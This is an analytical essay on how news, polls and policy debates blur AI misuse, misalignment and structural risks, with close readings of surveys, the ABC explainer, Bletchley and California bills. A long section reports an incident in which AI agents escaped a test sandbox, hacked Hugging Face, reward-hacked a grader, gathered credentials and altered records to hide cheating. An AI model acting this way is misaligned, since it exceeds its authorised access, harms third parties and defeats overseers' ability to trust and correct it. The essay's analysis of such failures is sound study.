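Critics often say stories about AI causing human extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They published their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

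Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

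Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024. Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. The table shows how ratings changed among people who read about existential risks. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

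| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
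| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about existential risk raised people's belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was less clear in Study 3, which used a ten-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

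One result supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people in Study 3, and the drop disappeared. But Study 3 included no Britons, so it can't rule out that the drop in Study 2 came from its British participants.

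The rating scales may also have missed some distraction. Participants rated each kind of harm separately, so they could rate them all highly, as respondents to the AI Impacts survey could. Distraction matters most when people have to choose, for example, which article to read or which cause to support. The first two studies included ranking questions, but the published test of distraction relies on the separate ratings.

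The experiments also can't show what happens in newsrooms or legislatures. An editor who puts a story about extinction on the front page has to leave out another story, and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Readers have no such limit on how many risks they can worry about. Reading five headlines in one sitting also differs from seeing weeks of coverage, as readers did in September 2026. Testing whether extinction displaces other subjects in the news would require counting articles on bias or job losses before and after a wave of warnings.

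Extinction stories may not rouse the public much in any case. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about personal harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise concern. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction to their own lives. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations and have a practical interest in what persuades people, but their finding fits the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected.

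### The public's ranking beside the experts'

Quinnipiac's September poll has the clearest evidence on what Americans fear most, but its best-known number doesn't show it. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Quinnipiac put the 73% figure in its headline, and International Business Times followed with *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

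Americans therefore resemble AI researchers in that many take the threat to humanity seriously, and more worry about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. The table compares the two groups on these and other topics, using Gallup (2026) for jobs.

| Topic | American public, 2026 | AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse or autonomous AI | 52% worry more about human misuse, 33% about AI agents | Nearly 25% of UCL answers were about how people use AI, 4% about alignment and control |
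| Threat to humanity | 73% are concerned about human survival | 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance (2023) |
| Pace of development | 64% say "too fast" | More than half favour slowing or stopping the most capable systems (2026) |
| Jobs | 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | 7.1% of UCL answers named jobs as the greatest worry (2024) |

The public and researchers seem to disagree most about jobs, but the surveys asked questions too different to confirm this. Gallup asked people what they expect, while the UCL team asked researchers what worried them most, and a researcher might expect heavy job losses and still worry more about malicious use. The public does seem more concerned about work than researchers are. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and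 about as many said the same about protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune mentioned the film *Terminator*, but his "No. 1 concern" was losing his job.

The public's top fear also depends on which options pollsters offer. In an April Fox News poll, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation (Balara, 2026). In the AP-NORC results, by contrast, concern about workers was level with concern about human control. The Fox poll asked about parts of life that AI might help or hurt, and did not include human survival.

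Survey results also depend on the answer options. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In the Pew survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so that pattern is much more reliable than any single percentage.

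People can view AI negatively without wanting to end it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about AI's scientific advances and wanted to slow development, not stop it. Americans' views also don't represent everyone's. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in the West.

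### What the online camps say about experts

People who argue about AI online often sort one another into camps. "Doomers" think AI is likely to destroy humanity, "accelerationists" want AI to advance faster, and "AI ethicists" focus on present harms such as bias. Researchers have measured these arguments far less than they have news coverage. There are good examples of each camp misdescribing experts, but they don't show how often this happens, and few involve accelerationists.

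Some of these descriptions can be checked against surveys. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Washington Post article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical" and traced it to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". That may be a fair history of the idea, but it was wrong about who took the risk seriously by then, because 48% of respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The *Nature* editors had better support for wanting more attention to present harms, since researchers rated deepfakes above runaway AI. But they also wrote of "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk, which poorly describes a concern that so many researchers share.

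The response to the distraction experiments shows that the camps can accept the same result and still quarrel. When Hoes announced the paper online, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that phrase "totally inappropriate" but accepted the finding, and argued that her evident scepticism about extinction made it more credible. Hoes was describing members of the public, so her paper is not evidence of what experts prioritise.

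Researchers often don't fit the camps that people assign them to in online arguments. Many scientists in Bao and colleagues' study were ambivalent, and some participants in Field's survey thought catastrophic risks were overstated but still worth researchers' concern.

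## How misuse, misalignment and structural risks are merged

People who argue about AI in public often treat "AI risk" as a single thing that experts either fear or dismiss. But the dangers that experts describe have different causes, and evidence about one may be little help in judging another. Someone who doubts that AI systems will turn on people may still expect terrorists to use them. People merge these risks when they treat a word for severity as if it named a cause, when they use the same word in different senses, and when they illustrate a warning about one danger with an example of another.

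### Words for severity that suggest a cause

"Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad an outcome would be, but people can easily hear "existential risk from AI" and picture a rogue machine.

Experts may also use "existential risk" to mean rogue AI. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), a mid-September explainer, quotes Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University. Das thinks the media hype about existential risk is "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening", but his reasons are all about rogue AI. He sees no plausible way for a model to keep improving itself until it escapes human control, because computing power and good data are scarce. He then describes a "more plausible" path to wide-scale destruction, in which someone asks an AI system how to make a biological weapon and releases one. He may think such a weapon would fall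 far short of ending humanity. If not, he was using "existential risk" to mean rogue AI, and anyone who read only his remark about hype would wrongly conclude that he is relaxed about AI disasters.

A local station's copy of the explainer, ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), adds a video caption in which experts from two Chicago-area universities call concerns about "humanity's demise" overblown. The caption gives no cause for the demise, so these experts may doubt that AI will rebel, that it will help someone start a plague, or both.

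"Catastrophic" covers even more kinds of harm. In the MIT Delphi study, losses of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and the panel gave environmental harm, which doesn't involve AI disobeying people, a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

### "Safeguards" and "control"

Other words change meaning depending on the speaker. "Safety" can mean preventing extinction or making a chatbot refuse rude requests, as the news counts showed. "Safeguards" is also ambiguous. The ABC explainer reports that several recent cyberattacks by AI agents all involved "the intentional removal of safeguards". In the best known of these, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, the word could refer to three different things.

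OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its models from helping with dangerous hacking, to measure how well they could hack. Those filters mainly prevent misuse. OpenAI had also never extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which can catch misalignment, to these tests. But it had left the barrier between the models and the internet in place, and the models broke through it themselves. A reader of the explainer could easily think that OpenAI had deliberately let them out.

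The word "control" causes more confusion, because it can mean the ability to stop a machine or power over other people. On 13 or 14 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in a post that AI could go very badly in two ways. Humans could lose control of it, or it could concentrate enormous power in the hands of one person, company or country (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). Scribner summarises Altman's "narrow middle path" as one where neither AI nor a small group of humans gains too much control.

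Reducing one of these two dangers can increase the other. A perfectly obedient AI system would remove the first, but it would also be the ideal tool for someone who wanted to dominate everyone else. Anyone who calls for "keeping humans in control" therefore needs to specify whether they mean all humans or only some. More recently, on 30 November, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, so that "people remain in control of the future", according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Limiting the AI's intelligence doesn't determine which people would be in control.

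Security specialists use "controls" in another sense, for technical restrictions such as passwords and firewalls. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, so "control" in the title must mean more than these restrictions.

### A warning about one danger, an example of another

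In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that almost all the AI leaders its writers had asked in private said their greatest worry was a form of misuse, someone making a killer pathogen with AI's help. To show how seriously experts take this risk, the article cites the MIT panel's estimates that dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons each have a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations.

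Both figures are correct, but neither is the probability of an engineered pandemic. The weapons category also covers cyberattacks, and the dangerous capabilities category includes AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves, whether or not a criminal is using them. Axios calls the pathogen scenario plausible but not likely. A reader who took the 12% as the probability of that scenario would probably have a more alarming view than the article presents.

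Axios also presents the leaders' private answers and the MIT results as a "rare agreement among AI experts". Few members of the MIT panel worked for leading AI companies, so the two groups are mostly different people. The leaders' fear of AI-derived bioweapons is real enough, since five of them, including Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had signed an open letter about the threat in June, but the MIT panel never ranked pathogens separately.

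### A close reading of the ABC explainer

The ABC explainer's headline refers to several threats, but its first sentence describes executives who warned of "a grave threat posed by the technology". The opening conveys their warnings through three remarks about severity. It quotes "serious" from Amodei's essay and "very badly" from Altman's post, and adds that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, had referred to his 2014 remark that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

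Amodei's and Altman's original warnings were much more specific than the opening. Both feared that people would lose control of AI. Amodei also listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and Altman also named concentrated power, but the opening leaves out these other fears. As ABC reports it, Musk made his comparison without naming a cause.

After the opening, ABC turns to particular dangers and asks analysts about them. The table sorts these passages by cause.

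| Speaker or passage | Subject | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABC's first scenario | AI escapes oversight, seizes infrastructure and kills millions of people or everyone | Misalignment |
| Peter Slattery, MIT | Whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement | None in particular, since this could worsen any danger |
| Krystal Jackson, Institute for Security and Technology | A swarm of AI agents attacks hospitals | Misalignment or a mistake |
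| Das | Someone makes a biological weapon with AI's help | Misuse |

Slattery's remarks are the easiest to misread. He says "I definitely lend credence to it" just after ABC reports that analysts disagree sharply about whether AI will escape and kill on a vast scale, so he seems to be taking the alarmed side. But he could give the idea some credence and still think it unlikely, and he goes on to stress how uncertain the feedback loop is. He also co-wrote the MIT study, whose panel put competition and concentrated power among the five most severe risks, but a reader who knew him only from this passage would associate him with AI escaping human control.

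Jackson warns of two different problems. She first imagines "vague instructions" leading a swarm to attack hospitals, which suggests that a person failed to explain what they wanted. She then says that nobody knows what goals or intentions a model will eventually develop, which is a worry about the model itself. Clearer instructions might prevent the first problem but would do little about the second. The two problems still overlap, because a well-aligned system shouldn't attack a hospital however vague its instructions are.

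The explainer separates misuse from rogue AI quite clearly once it reaches Das's scenario, which it attributes to a "malevolent individual". It supports this with a report Anthropic had released days earlier. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), the company had stopped people from using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. This is good evidence that people try to misuse AI, but not that anyone came close to a working weapon or that AI will escape human control. Similarly, Das's point about scarce computing power counts against self-improving AI but not against the risk of bioweapons, because a model doesn't need to improve itself to help someone make one.

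So the executives' warnings only partly match the dangers that ABC describes after them. Amodei had named both rogue AI and bioterrorism. Altman's post was about rogue AI and concentrated power, but the explainer's opening leaves out concentrated power. Lack of space can't fully explain the omission, because Scribner's very short article includes both of Altman's threats. Revell (2026) also reported both for Fox Business the day before the explainer came out, in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*.

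### Hacking or loss of control?

The Hugging Face intrusion is a useful second case because writers have described it in such different terms. The company first announced it on 16 July as a security incident, before anyone outside knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published after OpenAI had come forward, still reads like an ordinary break-in report, covering how the intruder got in and moved between systems, which suits a victim that has to repair its defences.

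The vocabulary changed after OpenAI revealed its role on 21 July. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* puts "attacker" in quotation marks and emphasises the escape. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of a test environment and "hacked into" Hugging Face. A month later, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called it a "rogue AI incident". *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on LessWrong, treats the case as clear evidence of misalignment. Willison commented on an online discussion whose title called it an "accidental attack", which suggests a mistake.

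OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports parts of all these descriptions. The company was testing whether its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared system for software packages. They used that system to reach the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

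Nobody directed the agents to carry out the attack, so it was not misuse. It was also more than a mistake, because several agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" or outside their task, and some of them carried on anyway. Others refused to take part. OpenAI describes the behaviour as misaligned and identifies reward hacking as a main driver: the agents looked for unintended ways to score well on the test.

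A false belief made the attack last longer. Most of the agents had already found the required answers by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they got them, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find the proper solutions. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so days of hacking gained them nothing. "Accidental" describes this part well, and it also fits OpenAI's failure to foresee what impossible tasks might lead to.

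Willison suspected the key to the incident was that it happened while OpenAI was training a new model. OpenAI's later account partly supports this. The intrusion happened during testing, but agents had started leaving one another notes during training in May, and training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating.

"Hacking" and "loss of control" are therefore compatible explanations. The agents hacked because they were misaligned, and loss of control could follow if people were unable to stop them. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, began stopping the test runs the same day, and had reportedly stopped everything involving that family of models by 23 July, although staff found one more version running on 29 July. Oversight failed seriously for many days, but this was not loss of control, because people were able to stop the agents. OpenAI is fairly careful in its wording, calling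 the incident a "warning shot" and saying that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

The ABC explainer makes the case sound closer to loss of control than OpenAI does. It reports, apparently from Jackson, that the agents "sought to deceive human monitors". OpenAI found that some agents tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the automated grader, but found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. The difference matters because a system that deceives its overseers is much harder to correct than one that cheats on a test. However, OpenAI has an obvious interest in the milder version. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately, and ABC cites their reports for the claim that the agents tried to cover their tracks.

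People also disagree about how deep the problem goes. According to OpenAI, the instructions and software around its public products can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold, and its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This suggests that ordinary precautions would have been enough. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another post on LessWrong, argues that the company is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI's own findings give this objection some support, since certain agents stopped working on their assigned tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. Better monitoring could catch such behaviour but wouldn't explain why it arose or stop a more capable model from hiding it.

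### Why structural risks drop out

Competition and concentrated power are among the MIT panel's most severe risks, but writers can easily leave them out when listing the threats that concern experts. One reason is that nobody sets out to create a race, and each participant can blame the others. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did so in September when he said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. In this argument the race is a reason to go faster, whereas the MIT specialists counted it as a danger in itself.

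A race also doesn't happen on a particular date or in a particular place. OpenAI could publish a day-by-day timeline of what its agents did in the Hugging Face attack, but nobody could do the same for competitive pressure, which might show up only as a safety team with slightly less time or a manager slightly less willing to stop a test.

Even people who take competition seriously tend to mention it as something that makes other dangers worse. Amodei names his risks in one sentence and adds in the next that a commercial race can make them "more acute", so anyone who copies only the list will leave out the race. ABC reports that some analysts consider a rogue-AI disaster likely if the industry "fails to impose adequate safeguards". The structural part of the problem is why a whole industry might fail to do so, and ABC gives it half a sentence. Karpf puts competition first, writing that a handful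 of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' money is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

Concentrated power gets more attention as a risk when there is someone to blame. Axios and Fox Business both reported Altman's warning about one person or company using a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, which is close to misuse. A more structural version, which nobody plans, is harder to put in a headline. The company with the best AI attracts the most customers, spends the revenue on more computing power and gradually becomes too important for any government to restrain.

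Job losses are largely a structural risk, but they are an exception to the neglect of such risks. A quarter of the news articles on AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues collected covered economic harm, probably because layoffs happen on particular days to people whom reporters can interview. The neglect therefore seems to apply mainly to structural risks without visible victims.

The Hugging Face case may also have a structural side. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the same kind of activity, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI attributes this to weak procedures for passing on warnings. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk is whether the danger would remain if the people involved had behaved differently, and here it might have.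 Anthropic and Meta also disclosed unauthorised attacks by their agents within a few months, and Amodei warned against treating the incident as one company's failure. Competition could explain why several companies ran powerful agents without enough supervision, but the companies also train their models in similar ways, so a shared technical flaw could produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what pressures the staff were under.

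### The case for joint categories

Merging risks is sometimes justified. Saeri and colleagues designed their category of dangerous capabilities to cover harms that could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident, and put harms that require a person to use AI as a weapon in a separate category, weapons and cyberattacks. A company deciding whether to build a model that can design viruses has good reason to consider everything that could go wrong with that ability at once.

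Causes can also combine in a single event. A misaligned system might pay people to do things it can't do itself, or trick them into it. There was a faint sign of this in July, when one of OpenAI's agents proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and invited the other agents to approve or veto the idea. It was told not to. An outsider who had received such an email and agreed would have become an unwitting accomplice, and it would have been hard to attribute the result to the machine alone or to a person alone.

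Competition is another argument for considering the risks together. It can worsen all of them, so one agreement to slow down could reduce several dangers, even if its supporters disagree about which is worst.

A joint label is most informative when the right response doesn't depend on the cause. Hugging Face replaced some of its stolen credentials before it learned that the intruder was a group of AI agents, and it would have had to do the same if the intruder had been a criminal gang. OpenAI reasonably warns that others may soon use similar agents to attack companies on purpose. The incident is direct evidence of what such agents can do, whoever directs them, but much weaker evidence of how many criminals will get hold of them. OpenAI's technical report sensibly discusses the lessons for security and alignment in separate chapters.

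The same label misleads when the response does depend on the cause. In his November essay, Amodei distinguishes misuse, which depends on the safeguards a developer puts in place, from loss of control, which depends on how carefully the developer trains the model and how well researchers can see what is going on inside it. Screening customers might keep a model away from terrorists, but it would not have helped in July, when the models were running on OpenAI's own computers. Some remedies for one danger can worsen another. Restricting the most capable models to a few trusted companies would make misuse harder, but it would also concentrate power in those companies.

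Categories that combine several risks mislead most easily when they come with a number. The MIT panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities applies only to the category as a whole, so writers can't attach it to one vivid example. Axios could have kept both the pathogen and the 12% by adding that the figure also covers misaligned AI, accidents and purely financial disasters.

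## What the confusion does to policy discussion

Lawmakers need to know more exactly than newspaper readers what might go wrong with AI, because they have to decide who must do what differently. A rule that keeps foreign spies away from a model doesn't stop the model from attacking other companies' computers unprompted, and testing one model can't stop two countries from racing each other. The table gives a real policy measure for each of three causes.

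| Cause | What can reduce it | Example | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Limits on who can use a model, and screening of users | A US order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | In force for 18 days in June 2026 |
| Misalignment | Testing and oversight of models | California's SB 53, under which developers must report models that dangerously deceive them to escape controls | In force since January 2026 |
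| Structural risk | Competition, labour and treaty policy | A US Senate bill to halt data center construction until laws prevent job losses from AI and share its gains | Sent to committee in March 2026 |

AI mistakes mostly call for ordinary product safety rules. These overlap somewhat with the remedies for misuse, since a test can also reveal that a model would help a poisoner, but a lawmaker who misidentifies the cause may still choose the wrong remedy.

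At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that he "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered the question about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had to point out that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear. A senator who wants to protect jobs might propose retraining or better unemployment insurance, neither of which would help if people lost control of AI.

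That July, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard a clearer account from Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023), Amodei distinguishes three kinds of risk: harms that AI already causes, such as bias; help with biological weapons, which he expected within two or three years; and a later threat to humanity from autonomous systems.

### Bletchley and the renamed institute

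A week before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak summarized expert opinion more fairly than most headlines did. He quoted the one-sentence extinction statement as the view of hundreds of leading AI experts, but added that some experts think such a disaster will never happen and that people did not need to lose sleep over it.

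The government planned the summit around two dangers from the most capable models, misuse and loss of control. Two days before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, published an open letter to Sunak. They objected that the organisers had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI and had focused too much on remote "existential risks". They wanted the summit to discuss harms such as being fired by an algorithm, unfair loan decisions and biometric surveillance.

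The letter described the summit's emphasis correctly, but "existential" was a poor description of the whole agenda. A cyberattack on a hospital is not a remote risk, and it would not threaten human survival. One of the summit's four discussions of risk covered effects on society, including elections, bias and inequality.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey closed a week before the summit and appeared the following January, so neither side could have cited it. Both sides could have used its results, since respondents rated inequality above runaway AI but many also took the risk of extinction seriously.

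On the summit's first day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech in London that stretched the meaning of "existential" further. If a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She had a fair moral point about present harms, but using the word this way makes it nearly useless for deciding what to regulate, because rules for health insurers have little in common with rules for preventing extinction.

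At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether intended or not. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy. The countries supported a scientific review led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute to test models. Sunak had announced the institute in the speech in which he quoted the extinction statement. This is good evidence that an expert warning helped to justify a decision, but it doesn't show that he would have decided otherwise without the warning.

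In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, supported the change, saying the institute had focused on security from the start. Kyle did not base the decision on a survey of what experts fear. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticized the exclusion of bias.

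The renaming came three days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the next major summit, in Paris. Some commentators saw the new name as a gesture to the Trump administration. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits others, including Hogarth's.

Britain kept working on misalignment after the name change, though someone who knew only the new name might think it had stopped, because "security" suggests protection from criminals and hostile states. In a House of Lords exchange published by Westminster Brief, a minister said that one of the institute's research focuses is AI capabilities that would test the limits of human control. The change did remove bias, a harm that over 30% of AI Impacts respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

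### California's two bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of powerful models, and the companies that rent them computing power, to have safeguards against "critical harms", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for legislators. These harms were mainly disasters that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting with little human oversight. The bill therefore covered both misuse and misalignment, but only when the harm was severe.

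A later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who describe risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in extinction. The letter shows how varied their worries are, but it supports only part of the bill, which did little about inequality or misinformation.

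Prominent experts disagreed about the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Russell wrote in support of it. The state's main business lobby cited opposition from "a renowned computer scientist" and from academic AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California (CalChamber, 2024). The computer scientist was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt open-source software and university research, and complained that it did not address bias or deepfakes. Her company had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

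Li objected largely to the remedy. A researcher can fear AI-designed viruses and still think that a particular bill would burden universities for little gain, so the split over SB 1047 is weak evidence of how many experts take catastrophic risk seriously. Other opponents disputed the danger. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that prominent people in the industry, including many who had raised safety concerns before, were now dismissing those worries as science fiction.

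Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. But he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then asked a group of experts, including Li, to propose a better approach.

The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the bill from the veto through the expert group, so the experts' influence is well documented. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The law leaves out SB 1047's outside audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

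SB 53 still covers misuse and misalignment. It names expert-level help with weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. It does little about structural risk beyond planning a public computing cluster, which could slightly reduce researchers' dependence on a few rich companies.

The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" is also much broader than the MIT panel's. Under SB 53, an incident qualifies if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. On the MIT scale, 60 deaths would be "substantial", two levels below catastrophic. A legislator who used the MIT panel's probabilities to argue for SB 53 would therefore be citing estimates for far larger disasters than the law's definition requires.

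### Expert figures in bills and speeches

American bills often begin with "findings", which set out the facts meant to justify the law. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, begin with ten "leading experts and industry leaders" who have warned of catastrophic consequences. The ten are Hinton and nine business leaders, two of whom, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, are also scientists.

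Some of the entries are hardly warnings. Jeff Bezos is listed because he reportedly wants robots to replace at least 600,000 Amazon warehouse workers, and Mark Zuckerberg because he is building an enormous data center. These may be good reasons to worry about AI, but they don't show that Bezos or Zuckerberg is worried about it.

The only probability of extinction in the findings is Hinton's "10 to 20 percent". This is two to four times the median in the AI Impacts survey, though nearly half of respondents gave at least 10%. A fair version of the finding would give both Hinton's estimate and the survey's median.

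The bill's job forecasts are further from the survey results. Its findings cite a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, that AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave only a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. That question covered more than office work and the answers are old, so they don't refute Suleyman. But the bill doesn't mention that many researchers expected much slower change.

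Sanders could have found better support for the bill in the same survey. The bill would halt data center construction until Congress passes laws to review AI products, prevent job losses and share the wealth AI creates, among other conditions. In the survey, 71% of respondents thought worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, which is much more relevant to the bill's economic provisions than Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction.

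In a floor speech on 25 February (Congressional Record, via GovInfo), Sanders cited a report estimating that AI could eliminate about 100 million American jobs within a decade, including 47% of truck drivers' jobs and 89% of fast-food workers'. Sanders's Senate committee staff produced these figures by asking ChatGPT how far AI could automate each occupation. The figures may prompt useful questions, but they are not expert opinion.

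Sanders has described expert opinion more carefully on some occasions than on others. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity." Scientists disagree about this, and some respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. In early December he spoke instead of a product that "leading experts warn could potentially wipe out all of humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), which is correct. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that he also allowed that the fears of "some of the leading experts" might be misplaced, but argued that he would rather be safe than sorry, an argument that doesn't require experts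 to agree.

Members of Britain's House of Lords have cited experts mainly through the extinction statement. In a debate on 8 January 2026, recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Goldsmith said that hundreds of AI experts had "recently" signed it, though they had done so more than two and a half years earlier. Another peer quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on "risks" from AI systems that may evade human control. The House of Lords Library briefing for the debate gives the full phrase as "potential future risks".

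That second peer thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, for help preparing the speech, according to Westminster Brief. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked the same group when he opened a debate on an international moratorium, according to Hansard. The record therefore shows that campaigners influenced what these peers said, but not whether they influenced government policy, because short debates of this kind end without a vote.

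People also still cite the 2022 AI Impacts survey in policy discussions. Lovkush's blog post about a Lords debate, *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, includes the claim that a majority of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence could cause an outcome as bad as extinction. This slightly inflates the version that spread in 2023, which referred to half of AI researchers, and adds superintelligence, which the survey's extinction questions did not mention.

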